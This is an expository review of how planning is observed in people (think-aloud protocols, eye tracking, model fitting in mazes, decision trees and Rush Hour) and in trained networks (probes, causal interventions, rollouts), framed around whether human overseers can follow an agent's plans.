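# How people and trained agents plan in puzzles, and what this means for human oversight of AI

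## How planning is observed in people and in trained networks

Planning means choosing actions by first considering what they would lead to. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have studied it by giving people puzzles and board games, whose rules are simple enough that a researcher can list every legal move. Computer scientists use similar puzzles to train learned agents, which are neural networks that learn how to choose actions through training instead of following hand-written rules. In both cases, an observer sees the moves but must use other evidence to infer what planning, if any, preceded them. This matters to an overseer, the person who must judge what an agent is about to do and whether to allow it, because knowing about a plan is most useful before the agent has carried it out.

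### One puzzle and three kinds of search

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must get the whole stack to another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a disc on a smaller one. If three discs (small, medium and large) start on the left peg and must end on the right peg, the shortest solution takes seven moves.

Forward search starts from the current position. Only the small disc can move, so there are two possible first moves, to the middle peg or to the right one. After either move, three moves are legal. The planner imagines each of them, then the moves that follow, until a sequence reaches the goal. Considering the future positions that would follow from a candidate move is called lookahead. The imagined moves form a search tree. Its depth is how many moves ahead the planner looks, and its breadth is how many first moves the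 planner considers.

Backward search through states starts from the finished stack. The last move must have put the small disc on top, so just before it the other two discs were already on the right peg and the small disc was on the left or middle peg. The planner steps back again from each of those positions and stops when it reaches the starting position. Every step still deals with a complete arrangement of the discs.

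A planner who reasons backward through subgoals looks for what is in the way instead of considering complete arrangements. The large disc has to get to the right peg. It cannot move until the other two discs are off it and the right peg is empty, so both smaller discs must first be on the middle peg. The medium disc can go there only if the small one is on the right peg. The small disc can move to the right peg now, so that is the first move. In other puzzles, such as Rush Hour, a blocked piece may have several ways out, and the subgoals then branch into what researchers call an AND-OR tree.

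A planner can make the same seven moves by using any of these methods correctly, so an observer cannot tell from the moves alone which method the planner used.

### Problem spaces and why search has to be selective

Much of the vocabulary for describing such searches comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who began writing programs that imitated human problem solving in the 1950s. Their *Human Problem Solving* (1971) distinguishes the task environment, which is the puzzle as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is the solver's own representation of it. Each point in a problem space is a state of knowledge, consisting of what the solver knows at that moment and can retrieve in a fraction of a second. At each step, the solver chooses a point to continue from and an operator, such as a legal move, to apply there.

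Two people can represent the same task as very different problem spaces. Simon and Newell give the example of arranging the pairings in a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants so that it needs the fewest matches. There are far too many possible trees of pairings to search. But each match eliminates exactly one player, so any arrangement needs 108 matches, and a solver who represents the problem that way has nothing to search. An observer who expected a search through pairings would be baffled by this solver's behaviour.

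In means-ends analysis, a solver moves through a problem space by comparing the current state with the goal, picking a difference between them, and applying an operator that addresses it. If something blocks the operator, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, as in the reasoning about the large disc. Newell and Simon built the method into the General Problem Solver, a 1957 program. Means-ends analysis does better on the Tower of Hanoi than hill climbing, which accepts only steps that look like progress. Suppose a solver measures progress by counting the discs on the right peg. The first move of the shortest solution raises the count to one, but the third returns it to zero, so a hill climber would reject the third move.

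Some such guidance is necessary because search trees grow quickly. In a review of the field, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out that a planner who makes N decisions in a row, with K options at each, faces K to the power N possible sequences. Ten options and six decisions give a million sequences, and a seventh decision makes it ten million. Even the three-disc tower, which has only 27 possible arrangements, allows well over a thousand sequences of seven moves, because a sequence can pass through the same arrangement more than once. For chess, Simon and Newell put the size of the space at perhaps 10 to the power 120. From think-aloud data, they estimated that a person visits about ten states of knowledge a minute, so a space of a few thousand states is effectively infinite for a human solver. Most people find even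 the five-disc tower very hard, though it has only 243 arrangements.

Two search methods from computer science recur in models of both people and machines. Best-first search keeps a list of the positions it has reached, roughly estimates how promising each one is, and always continues from the most promising one. In a two-player game, it extends the line in which both sides make the moves that look best for them so far. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations from the current position and averages the results for each available move. It directs later simulations partly towards moves that have turned out well and partly towards moves it has hardly tried.

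Best-first search requires a lot of memory, because the planner must remember every abandoned position in case it becomes the best one again. Simon and Newell thought that people therefore couldn't use it. The solvers they studied usually continued from their current position, or followed one narrow line of moves and then returned to a base position to start another, a habit that Adriaan de Groot had described in chess players. Simon and Newell attributed the habit to the small capacity of short-term memory and added that a system without such limits, such as one that works in parallel, might search quite differently. A trained network may well be such a system, which is a reason not to assume that its plans look like a person's.

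### Evidence from people

The most direct way to observe planning in people is the think-aloud protocol, a record of what a person says while solving a problem. Many psychologists long distrusted it because they saw it as a form of introspection. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) defended it with a theory of where the words come from. People can report what they are attending to, which is whatever short-term memory holds at that moment, perhaps four familiar items. Saying a thought that is already in words takes almost no effort. Putting an image into words may slow the work a little without changing its course. But asking for reasons makes the speaker produce thoughts that the task itself would not have prompted.

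For a protocol to be trustworthy, solvers should voice their thoughts during the task, not afterwards, and without explaining them. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warm-up exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud, because people, especially students, are used to explaining themselves. A good protocol consists of fragments like "carry the 2" that would make a poor explanation. Ericsson and Simon were replying to Peter Smagorinsky, who argued that turning thought into speech changes the thought. They answered that his examples came from speech addressed to a listener, and that about 30 further studies in their 1993 review supported their account. These studies found no systematic change in the sequence of thoughts when people merely think aloud, whereas explaining often changes performance, mostly for the better. The evidence is good but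 indirect, since a silent solver leaves no record of thoughts to compare with the spoken one.

Ericsson and Simon identified several gaps that remain even in a protocol that meets every condition. When a person recognises that a move is right, only the result is left in short-term memory, so they cannot say what features showed it. Practice has a similar effect, because the intermediate steps of a well-rehearsed procedure stop passing through short-term memory. In an early study of mechanical puzzles, people who could solve a puzzle repeatedly gave only a sketchy account of how they did it. Solvers also tend to fall silent when the work is hardest, for example while they reorganise how they see the whole problem. Protocols therefore give the least detail about fluent experts and the most difficult moments, where an observer would most like to have it.

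How an observer asks also affects the strength of the evidence. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone used a particular subgoal: the solver mentions it unprompted while working, names it when asked which subgoals they used, or says yes when asked whether they used it. All three reports have the same logical content, but the "yes" is the weakest evidence because a person can give it without remembering anything about solving the problem.

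Eye tracking doesn't require people to describe their thoughts. A camera records where their gaze rests and where it jumps, and researchers assume that people are thinking about what they look at. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* (2022) describes a trial in which the participant looked first at the goal, then back towards the start, roughly along the route they later took. Just before moving, they looked forward along the beginning of that route. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) reports that over the course of a 15-second planning phase, people's gaze rested longer at each stop, made shorter jumps and settled closer to the path they were about to follow.

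The assumption behind these readings can fail, because people can attend to something without looking at it. *Covert orienting* (Foulsham and Kingstone, 2025) collects examples from social life. In one experiment, participants who had to observe a stranger looked straight at the person on video, but watched a live stranger nearby from the corner of the eye. People may change where they look merely because they believe somebody can see it. A person alone with a maze has much less to hide, so this objection is weaker for puzzles than for conversations. But gaze in puzzles can be hard to interpret for other reasons. A maze shows every future position on the screen, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi or chess the player has to imagine them, and may stare at one square while imagining several moves. A gaze that runs backward from the goal fits a backward search, but it could also come from a person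 checking a route already found.

The easiest evidence to collect is the moves and the time each one takes. The order of the moves is sometimes informative too. Simon and Newell gave people the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, yet solvers filled in the letters in nearly the same order, beginning with T, because each new digit narrowed the options in one column more than in the others. One would expect this order from a solver who works step by step with little memory to spare.

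More often, researchers write a model of the planning process, fit it to a person's choices and see how well it predicts them. Kuperwajs and colleagues call this the primary method in the field because planning can't be observed directly. Researchers can compare the planning model with a myopic model, which scores only the position right after each candidate move. If the myopic model predicts the choices as well as a model with lookahead does, the choices are no evidence that the person looked ahead.

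More than one explanation can fit the same choices. In the two-step task, a first choice between two options usually leads to one particular second stage and occasionally to another, where a second choice may earn money. A planner who knows which transitions are common should respond differently to a reward depending on whether it followed a common or a rare one. Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from reward alone with no model of the world, should favour whatever was rewarded. People appeared to mix the two. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe later work arguing that a sophisticated model-free learner could produce the planner's pattern, and other work arguing that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task could produce the model-free one. Their review also describes a model built around best-first search that accurately predicts human moves in four-in-a-row, although Simon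 and Newell had argued that people lack the memory for that kind of search. Both claims can be right about their own data, because a model can predict which move a person picks without following the same steps in the same order.

Response times also constrain explanations of how people plan. A long pause suggests effort, but the player may be looking further ahead, comparing more first moves or recovering a forgotten sequence of moves.

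### Evidence from networks

A researcher can record every number inside a network, return it to the same position as often as necessary, and run it again with one thing changed. No instrument gives researchers nearly this much access to planning in people. But the network's numbers have no labels, and most of the work is working out what they represent.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. To build one, a researcher runs the agent through many positions, records one layer's activity at each, and labels each record with the fact of interest, such as which peg the agent will move the large disc to some moves later. The classifier, often just a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, learns to predict the label from the activity. The researcher then tests it on positions it was not trained on. If it does well, the layer's activity contains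 enough information to predict the agent's later move.

A probe that predicts later moves from a network's activations does not by itself show that the network plans. In a puzzle without chance, the present position determines all of a fixed agent's later moves, and the network receives that position as input. The probe may therefore be working out those moves itself from information about the position. To guard against this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on an untrained copy of the network, and check that the trained layer gives clearly better results. Even if it does, the information may be a by-product that no later computation uses, so the probe does not show that the network's choice of move depends on it.

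A causal intervention tests that dependence by changing part of the activity and checking whether the action changes. If a probe reads "large disc to the right peg", the researcher can alter the activity so that the probe would read "large disc to the middle peg" and let the agent continue. The result supports dependence if the agent then makes moves that suit the altered plan, while random changes of the same size have no such effect. A change in behaviour alone proves little, since a large enough disturbance will disrupt any network. A failed intervention does not prove that the network does not use the information, because there may be a second copy elsewhere in the network.

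Another source of evidence is the reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, suggest that such traces may be viewed as an expression of the principles behind think-aloud protocols. Both are step-by-step records in words, made before the answer. But Ericsson and Simon's case for trusting protocols rests on a theory of human short-term memory and on an instruction not to explain. Neither applies to a network whose training may have rewarded right answers, readable explanations or both. The trace also has a function that human thinking aloud mostly lacks, because the model uses its own earlier text as input when it writes the rest. The text can therefore be part of the computation, or it can be an account that the answer does not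 depend on, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone. Interventions help here too, since a researcher can change a move in the middle of the trace, or cut the trace short, and see whether the answer follows the edited text.

### Three questions about a planner

These instruments bear on three easily confused questions: whether the agent plans, meaning that considering later positions affects what it does now; whether its method is like a person's; and whether an overseer could follow that method well enough and early enough to object to a bad move. A successful intervention on a network's representation of its future moves is strong evidence about whether it plans, but does not show how the network arrived at those moves. An overseer without access to the network's activity also learns nothing from the intervention at the time.

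A planning method can be humanlike without people being able to follow it. A chess master who recognises the right move at sight is using a human method, but neither the master nor a bystander can lay out the steps. A program that searched exactly as people do, but visited a million positions a second instead of ten a minute, would also be too fast for anyone to follow.

A bad match to human planning can also be easy to inspect. Few people would solve the three-disc tower by listing all 27 arrangements and marking how far each one is from the goal, but anyone can check a program's list by hand. If Simon and Newell were right about human memory, best-first search is also unlike human planning, yet a program that uses it can print every position it considered, with its score. An overseer could read the whole printout for a small problem. For a large problem, the printout would still be complete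 and accurate, but it would be far too long to read.

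## Mazes and decision trees: where people look while they plan

Researchers learn the most from eye tracking when each future position has its own place on the screen and people have a reason to look at that position while they consider it. *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking* (Callaway, Yu and Mattar, 2024) uses a task designed to have both properties.

### A decision tree in a circle

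Eleven locations stand in a circle, with arrows between some of them. Each is worth between −8 and +8 points. The player clicks from one location to the next along the arrows, collecting points and never going back, until there are no more arrows to follow. Each move is a choice between two options, and the arrows form a search tree between three and five moves deep. Points and arrows change on every trial, so players can't rely on routes that scored well before. A location's points appear only while the player looks at it. Neighbours in the circle need not be connected, so players have to keep track of how they would reach each location. They have 15 seconds to plan and make all their moves.

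The analysis covered 28 people and 2,585 trials. Players found a best possible route on 63% of trials and earned 75% of the available points. A myopic player, who always takes the better of the next two locations, would have earned 73%, so the scores alone are poor evidence of lookahead. The individual choices are better evidence, because they depended on later rewards about 57% as strongly as on immediate ones.

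Before their first move, players looked at each location one step away an average of 1.55 times, but at each location five steps away only 0.26 times. In 38% of gaze shifts, players looked from a location to one of its children, the two locations they could visit next. In another 17%, they looked to a sibling, the alternative to the location just viewed, and in 12% they looked back to the parent, the location before it. All three kinds of shift were more common than chance would predict. Players were therefore following the arrows with their eyes, even though the layout didn't help them do so.

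Callaway and colleagues found that players became gradually less likely to look further ahead as they moved down the decision tree. Many models of human planning instead include a depth limit, a fixed number of moves beyond which people do not look. With each step down the tree, the fitted odds that a player would go on to look at a child node fell by about two-thirds, and individual players showed the same smooth pattern. A penalty for each mental step could explain this decline. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, by Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, defines the best planner as the one that maximises the value of the finished plan minus the total penalty for the steps used to make it. Such a planner could stop early on one trial and late on another, depending on what it had found so far.

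Another common idea is pruning, or abandoning a branch of the tree after meeting a large loss. Huys and colleagues proposed it in 2012 to explain why people did badly in a task where the best route often began with a heavy penalty. The pruning model predicted people's choices better than the alternatives, such as a model in which people care less about later rewards. In the circle task, losses had only a weak effect. Going from a loss of eight points to a gain of eight raised the fitted odds of continuing down a path by roughly a third. The effect was also close to linear, whereas in the standard pruning model large losses have a disproportionate effect. The losses were large enough to trigger pruning, since −8 was slightly more extreme relative to the other rewards than the largest penalty in the earlier task. Callaway and colleagues suggest that pruning may be a habit that people can form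 only when the same moves keep bringing the same losses.

### Comparing gaze with two search methods

People who plan by best-first search should look in different places from people who plan by Monte Carlo tree search. A best-first searcher should keep looking at the frontier, the locations they have not seen but whose parents they have. Someone using Monte Carlo tree search should follow each simulated route from parent to child until it ends, then look back at the start.

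The looks between siblings fit best-first search, because a simulated route never passes between siblings. In a shorter paper on the same data, Callaway and colleagues report that 52% of looks were at the frontier, which also fits best-first search. Players preferred locations they had never seen, but among those they had seen, the number of earlier looks made little difference, whereas Monte Carlo tree search predicts a preference for the locations with the fewest.

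Other findings fit Monte Carlo tree search better. Gaze shifts to a child were the most common, and players tended to choose the child that they already knew led to more points. Best-first search is guided by the points collected on the way to a location, but there is little evidence that these points affected where players looked. The longer paper found no reliable effect, and the shorter one, which examined only shifts to the frontier, found a weak one. Also, 41% of players' looks were at locations they had already seen, which a best-first searcher with a good memory would not need to revisit. But when players stopped following a route, they often did not return to the beginning. Of the gaze shifts that did not go to a child, 37% went to a location one step from the start, where a new simulated route might begin, and 56% went somewhere deeper.

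Neither method explains why players looked at the same locations repeatedly. The more often players had looked at a location, the more likely they were to visit it, whatever it was worth. If they had been looking again to firm up their estimate of its value, extra looks at a bad location should have made them less likely to choose it. Callaway and colleagues tentatively suggest that players remembered the points fairly well but could not hold the whole frontier in mind, so they had to retrace the arrows to find the places to consider next. If so, people can do something close to best-first search despite the memory limits that Simon and Newell pointed to, as long as they can look back at the display for what they don't remember.

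### Sweeps through virtual mazes

*Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* reports on 13 people who navigated virtual arenas using a headset and joystick. The five arenas ranged from an almost open field to a maze in which most pairs of places had only one workable route between them. The obstacles were low enough to see over. On each trial, participants had to find a banana, which vanished a fifth of a second after they looked at it, and then walk to where it had been. On average, their routes were only about 1.1 times as long as the shortest possible ones.

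The experimenters counted a sweep when a participant's gaze ran steadily along the route they later took, in either direction, for longer than chance would predict and over at least a fifth of its length. Before participants set off, backward sweeps from the goal took up 5.6% of the time and forward sweeps 5.2%. While they walked, backward sweeps fell to 1.9% and forward sweeps rose to 10.5%. The first sweep of a trial was more likely to run backward if it came before any movement. Forward sweeps clustered at the turns, where participants looked ahead along the next stretch.

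Sweeps occurred in a larger share of trials when the maze was more complex (a correlation of 0.73), and people made more backward sweeps before moving when the route had more turns. Sweeps are therefore unlikely to be an idle habit. Still, they took up only about a tenth of the time before movement and became more likely as that time passed, which would also fit people checking a route they had already found. Puzzles that reward backward reasoning, such as Rush Hour, offer a better test of whether people work backward.

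Participants spent most of the remaining time looking at the spot where the banana had been: about 66% of the time before moving. To find out whether their other looks were useful, the experimenters calculated how much each passage or obstacle mattered on a given trial. They worked out the value V of the starting point, which depends on the length of the shortest route to the goal, once with the passage open and once with it closed. The relevance of the passage is the squared difference:

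relevance = (V with the passage open − V with the passage closed)²

A gap has high relevance if closing it would force a long detour, and zero relevance if it is in a far corner. Before moving, people looked at relevant places much more than chance would predict. In the harder arenas, they looked less at the goal and more at the passages that determined the route. In the easiest arena, the relevance of the places they looked at fell to chance once looks at the goal were excluded. Someone watching only their eyes would therefore learn more about the route in a maze than in an open field, where their gaze would reveal the destination.

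This observer would have a harder job than the experimenters, because the method for detecting sweeps compares the gaze with the route the person later took, which the observer would not yet know. About a fifth of eye movements went to places other than the goal or the chosen route, and some of these followed alternative routes of similar length. Before the person moves, the observer may be unable to tell whether they are looking along a route they will choose or one they will reject.

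### Planning or gathering information

In both experiments, people had to look around to learn about the problem. A critic could therefore argue that their gaze shows them gathering information, and that any planning happens afterwards, when gaze doesn't reveal it. Callaway and colleagues answer that in everyday life, people often plan while they gather information. People use maps to plan routes and calendars to plan their weeks, and they look at the board when they play board games. In four-in-a-row, gaze correlates with the steps that a planning model predicts. Callaway and colleagues add that most eye-tracking research on simple choices already assumes that people think about what they look at.

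The second answer shows only that the assumption is widespread. The first is more convincing, but even on that answer, the task does not separate the two activities. Still, gaze in the circle task firmly limits what a plan could have contained, because players cannot weigh points they never saw. When Callaway and colleagues counted only the rewards a player had looked at, later rewards influenced choices about 94% as strongly as immediate ones, up from 57%. The players had seemed short-sighted mainly because they had not looked at the later rewards.

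The first version of *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* interpreted the eye movements as active sensing, meaning that people direct their eyes to reduce their uncertainty. Peer reviewers asked for alternative explanations. The revised version discusses one in which people take in the layout through peripheral vision, and their eyes then follow what they recall without contributing to the plan. Its authors suspect that this could be enough to explain gaze in uncluttered spaces but not in complex ones. They also played down the contrast between sensing and planning, including in the title. The reviewers had worried about the small sample of nine people too. Four more people then took part, and the main results held for most individuals.

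Using the same virtual mazes, Lakshminarasimhan, Zhu and Angelaki (2023), in *Planning By Active Sensing*, argue that people plan as they look. Participants paused for about as long before their last trials in an arena as before their first, which suggests that they gathered the information afresh each time. The paper turns this idea into an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the walls and "looks" first at the starting point. It corrects its map around that point, updates its estimate of the best move there, and looks next at the place where that move would lead, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal. The number of looks grows in proportion to the length of the route, however large the maze is. The algorithm shows that a planner can work this way, but it doesn't fully describe how people plan, because it traces routes forward from the start, whereas people's first sweep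 before moving more often ran backward.

The time available probably also matters. Eluchans and Pezzulo (2026) report in *Problem difficulty and waiting time shape the level of detail* that difficulty and waiting time both affect how detailed people's visual strategies are and how they unfold. Percentages from a task with a 15-second limit may not apply to people with no time limit.

### Going back on a first guess in the H-maze

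Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, used a maze shaped like the letter H. A ball enters the crossbar and disappears, so people cannot find it by looking. It travels left or right, then up or down to one of four exits. A click sounds when the ball enters the crossbar, when it turns and when it reaches the exit. Because the arms have different lengths, a person who judges the two intervals between clicks well can work out which way the ball went. People are inferring a route already taken, which is not planning in the strict sense, but they still have to search a small tree of possible routes and may need to revise an early decision.

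The ideal method is to compare both intervals with all four routes at once. A hierarchical strategy uses the first interval to choose a side and the second to choose between the two exits there. A counterfactual strategy starts the same way but goes back to consider the other side if neither exit on the chosen side fits the second interval well. A postdictive strategy waits for both intervals before choosing a side. Among 47 people tested online, the counterfactual model predicted the answers best. The experimenters had measured each person's accuracy at judging time in a separate task, so they did not have to adjust it to make a model fit.

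They also tracked people's eyes in the laboratory, but obtained usable recordings from only four. The four tended to look towards one side before the last click and sometimes switched to the other side afterwards. They switched most often when the halves of the crossbar were similar in length, and more often when they had first looked to the wrong side. Switching could not show them where the ball was, but it may have helped them compare the lengths of the arms again. This pattern and the longer response times on trials with a difficult first decision both support the counterfactual account. However, four people are too few to show how common the eye movements are.

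Further experiments suggested why people do not use the ideal method. They did worse than an ideal observer when they had to follow four invisible balls at once, which points to a limit on parallel processing. They were also less accurate when the maze appeared only after the clicks, so they had to remember the intervals and then apply them to the maze. When people could choose whether to uncover a hidden half of the maze, those who had been more accurate with remembered intervals uncovered it more often on trials where it contained the right exit. This relationship was modest and explained about 17% of the variation between people.

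Ramadan and colleagues then trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, on the same task. A network with no restriction on parallel processing behaved like the ideal method. One that had to choose a side before examining the exits there behaved hierarchically. The networks' answers resembled people's only when the researchers combined this restriction with two other conditions. They rewarded the network for choosing the exit most consistent with its own noisy measurements, rather than the correct exit, and they made those measurements noisier whenever it reconsidered. When they added very little noise, the network again resembled the ideal method, and when they added a great deal, it almost never revised its first choice.

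These limits are enough to make the networks produce humanlike answers in this task. But the researchers imposed the limits, and the unrestricted network behaved differently, so the results do not show that a network would arrive at the human strategy on its own. Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge that some untested mixture of strategies might fit people better than the counterfactual model does.

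### A network that moves its eyes

Li, Watters and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task*, compared a network's gaze with people's directly. Fourteen people saw a square maze with a marked entrance and had to find where the path from it came out. The researchers built a recurrent network that sees sharply only near the point it is looking at, as people do, and decides where to look next. They trained three versions of it on random mazes, without fitting any of them to individual human eye movements:

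- The EXIT version had to get its gaze to the exit in as few steps as possible.
- The SIM version had to report the position of an imaginary ball rolling along the path at constant speed. Nothing in its training specified where it should look.
- The HYBRID version had to do both.

The SIM version's gaze was closest to people's. On a measure of the area between two gaze paths, where lower scores mean greater similarity, it scored 0.68, against 0.81 for HYBRID and 1.14 for EXIT. Pairs of people scored 0.75 on average, so on average, people's gaze paths were closer to the network's than to each other's. This can happen when a model's paths vary less than people's do. Li and colleagues conclude that people may solve these mazes by imagining something moving along the path.

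The match between the network and people has several limits. The researchers set the ball's speed by dividing the length of the path by the number of eye movements people made, so the size of the network's steps partly reflects the human data. The network followed the path more closely than people, who cut corners, and its jumps were longest along the horizontal and vertical corridors, while people's went about equally in all directions. It also made one eye movement per step, so it cannot predict how long people pause. The biggest limit is that the maze's path never branches, so nobody has to choose between routes. The result supports the idea that people follow a path by simulation, but it cannot show how they decide which path to simulate.

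### A network that learns when to think

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave a network a choice of routes and an incentive to keep planning short. The task was a four-by-four grid with walls and a hidden goal. A player who left the grid on one side reappeared on the opposite side. After finding the goal, the player restarted from random positions and had to return to the goal as many times as possible in 20 seconds. Ninety-four people played online, and the researchers estimated their thinking time by subtracting from each response time the time a person needs just to see the position and press a key.

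At every step, the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of its 20 seconds, or carry out a rollout, which took 120. In a rollout, it simulated up to eight moves, using its own learned predictions of where each would lead, and then received the simulated sequence as input, along with a signal for whether it reached the goal. The researchers built in rollouts and set how long they took, but the network had to learn from reward when to use them.

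There is strong evidence that the rollouts affect what the network does. When the researchers forced it to run more rollouts before setting off, it needed fewer moves to reach the goal. Most of this benefit disappeared when they withheld the results. An imagined route that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first move of that route, and a failed one made it less likely. The network also collected fewer rewards when the researchers shuffled the timing of the rollouts without changing their number. By the standard of causal intervention, the network plans and has learned to do so at useful moments.

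The network's similarity to people is much weaker. Both people and the network spent longer thinking when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a new trial. But across individual decisions, human thinking time had a correlation of only 0.19 with the network's probability of starting a rollout. Its correlation with distance to the goal was higher, at 0.27, and after the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07. That is reliably above zero but would barely help an observer predict when a particular person will pause to think.

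The network also needed eight million training episodes, while people played well after reading instructions and seeing a demonstration. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people bring a general planning ability to any new task, whereas the network had to learn both the structure of the mazes and how to use its rollouts. The network can only simulate moves forward from its current position, so it has no counterpart to the backward sweeps in the virtual mazes.

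Brain recordings offer some support for the idea behind the model. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, sometimes replays sequences of places while an animal stands still. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats and found that a rat was more likely to take the first step of a replayed route if that route reached the goal without crossing a wall. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more beneficial. Neither finding shows that the replay caused the choice, whereas the interventions on the network could test for causation.

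Each rollout is an explicit list of moves the network simulated, so a researcher can read them directly. Near the goal, though, the network often moves without a rollout, so there is no list to check.

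## Rush Hour and Tower of London: how people reason backward from a goal

The backward sweeps of gaze in the virtual mazes were not conclusive evidence that people plan backward from a goal. People have more reason to do so in sliding-block puzzles. In Rush Hour, which Nob Yoshigahara created in the 1970s, cars two or three squares long stand on a six-by-six board. Each car can move only forward or backward and cannot pass through another car. The player must move the red car to the right-hand edge of the board. Sliding a car any number of squares counts as one move.

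Most legal moves do nothing to help the red car, so a forward search wastes effort on them. A backward search through complete arrangements can also waste effort, because a puzzle usually has many finished arrangements, and a planner who steps back from them may consider positions the player could never reach. Asking what is in the way avoids both kinds of waste. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* (Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues, 2024) turned this way of thinking into a model that predicts people's moves.

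### An AND-OR tree for one position

In their simplest example, the red car needs to move one square to the right, but Car 1 stands across its path. Car 1 can move down one or two squares. It would also clear the path by moving up two squares, but Car 2 and Car 3 block it in that direction. The tree grows from the goal:

1. The main goal is to free the red car. Only one action achieves this, which is moving the red car to the right.
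2. Car 1 blocks that action, so getting Car 1 out of the way becomes a subgoal.
3. Three actions would achieve the subgoal: moving Car 1 down one square, down two squares or up two squares. Nothing blocks the downward moves, so those branches end there.
4. The upward move has two subgoals of its own, because both Car 2 and Car 3 must get out of the way first. The player can move either of them to the left immediately, so these branches end too.

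Each subgoal is an OR node, because any one of the actions below it is enough to achieve it. Each action is an AND node, because the player must achieve every subgoal below it before taking it. James Slagle introduced such trees to computing in 1963, in a program that solved calculus problems.

The branches end in four moves: the two downward moves of Car 1, and the leftward moves of Car 2 and Car 3. Olieslagers and colleagues call these sensible moves because each serves a subgoal that leads back to the main goal. A sensible move isn't always a good one. For example, moving Car 2 left starts a long sequence to achieve what Car 1 could do in one move.

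Anyone who can see the board can draw this tree before the player touches a car, and can then give a reason for every sensible move. But in a crowded position, the same move may appear on several branches, so an observer can't tell from the move alone which subgoal the player had in mind.

A branch can also loop. *A Structural Complexity Measure for Predicting Human Planning Performance* (Ragni, Steffenhagen and Fangmeier, 2011) shows a position in which a second car blocks the red car, a third blocks the second and a fourth blocks the third. The fourth car cannot get out of the way until the red car moves.

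### The chance of stopping at each subgoal

The model of Olieslagers and colleagues has one adjustable number, γ (gamma), which they fit separately to each person. In the model, each time a person reaches a subgoal, including the main goal, the person stops thinking with probability γ and makes a random legal move. Otherwise, the person chooses one of the actions that would achieve the subgoal, each with equal probability. If the action is available, the person takes it. If something blocks it, the person chooses one of the obstacles, again with equal probability, and removing that obstacle becomes the next subgoal.

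The average fitted value of γ was 0.07, so a typical person continues past each subgoal with probability 0.93. In the example, they must get past two subgoals (freeing the red car and moving Car 1) before choosing among the three ways to move Car 1. Each way therefore receives

0.93² / 3 ≈ 0.29

The two downward moves each keep their probability of 0.29. The upward move is not available, so its share is split between Car 2 and Car 3. Moving each car is a further subgoal at which the person may stop, so moving either one left has a probability of 0.93³ / 6, or about 0.13. The remaining 0.16 is the probability that the person stopped along the way and moved at random.

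If someone who never stopped would make a sensible move with probability q, and the branch leading to that move has d subgoals, the model gives the move a probability of q × (1 − γ)^d. With γ at 0.07, a move two subgoals deep keeps 86% of q, and a move ten subgoals deep keeps 48%. Longer chains of reasoning are therefore less likely in the model, but there is no fixed limit on their length. Similarly, players in the circle task became gradually less likely to look further down the tree. When a branch loops, the model divides that branch's probability among the other branches, as if the person had noticed the loop and started again.

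### How 42 people played

Olieslagers and colleagues recruited 42 people online and gave each of them up to 70 puzzles with nine cars. Each puzzle's shortest solution took 5, 9, 12 or 14 moves. Players could skip puzzles but earned a bonus for completing more of them. On average they attempted 52 and completed 86% of those, which produced 46,965 board positions to analyse.

About 80% of people's moves were sensible when they were far from a solution, and about 90% were when they were close. A player moving at random would have made far fewer sensible moves, especially near the end. Among the sensible moves, people preferred those with the fewest subgoals between the move and the main goal.

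Their mistakes also followed a pattern. Each move brings the player one move closer to a solution, takes them one move further away, or leaves the distance unchanged. When people were closest to a solution, they moved closer about 85% of the time and almost never moved further away, even though a larger share of the available moves were mistakes than earlier in the puzzle. Far from a solution, they more often undid the move they had just made or moved the same car twice in a row. The model reproduced all these trends.

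Olieslagers and colleagues compared their model with the Eureka model, which resembles an earlier one by Jarušek and Pelánek. The Eureka model assumes that people move at random until they are within a certain number of moves of a solution. From then on they see the solution and make the best move, apart from occasional lapses. Although the model has two adjustable numbers for each person, the distance and the rate of lapses, it was much worse at predicting moves that had not been used to fit it. It also implies that people improve suddenly once they are within that distance, whereas they improved gradually.

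This is good evidence against the idea that people wander aimlessly until they have a flash of insight, but weaker evidence that they reason backward. Someone who searched forward, and judged each position by how many cars still blocked the red car, would probably also make mostly sensible moves and fewer mistakes near the end. The comparison did not include a forward-search model of that kind. Olieslagers and colleagues also had data only on people's moves, not on where they looked or what they said.

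### Tower of London and the difficulty of a puzzle

*A computational model of backward reasoning in human problem solving*, a later preprint, applies the same approach to both Rush Hour and the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of London, the player rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a target that specifies where every ball must end up, whereas in Rush Hour only the red car has to reach a particular place. A ball can't move while another sits on top of it, so it is natural to ask what is in the way. The preprint again fits a model with a single adjustable number to each person, and reports that it captured the main trends in both puzzles while the alternative models did not. This makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on some peculiarity of Rush Hour.

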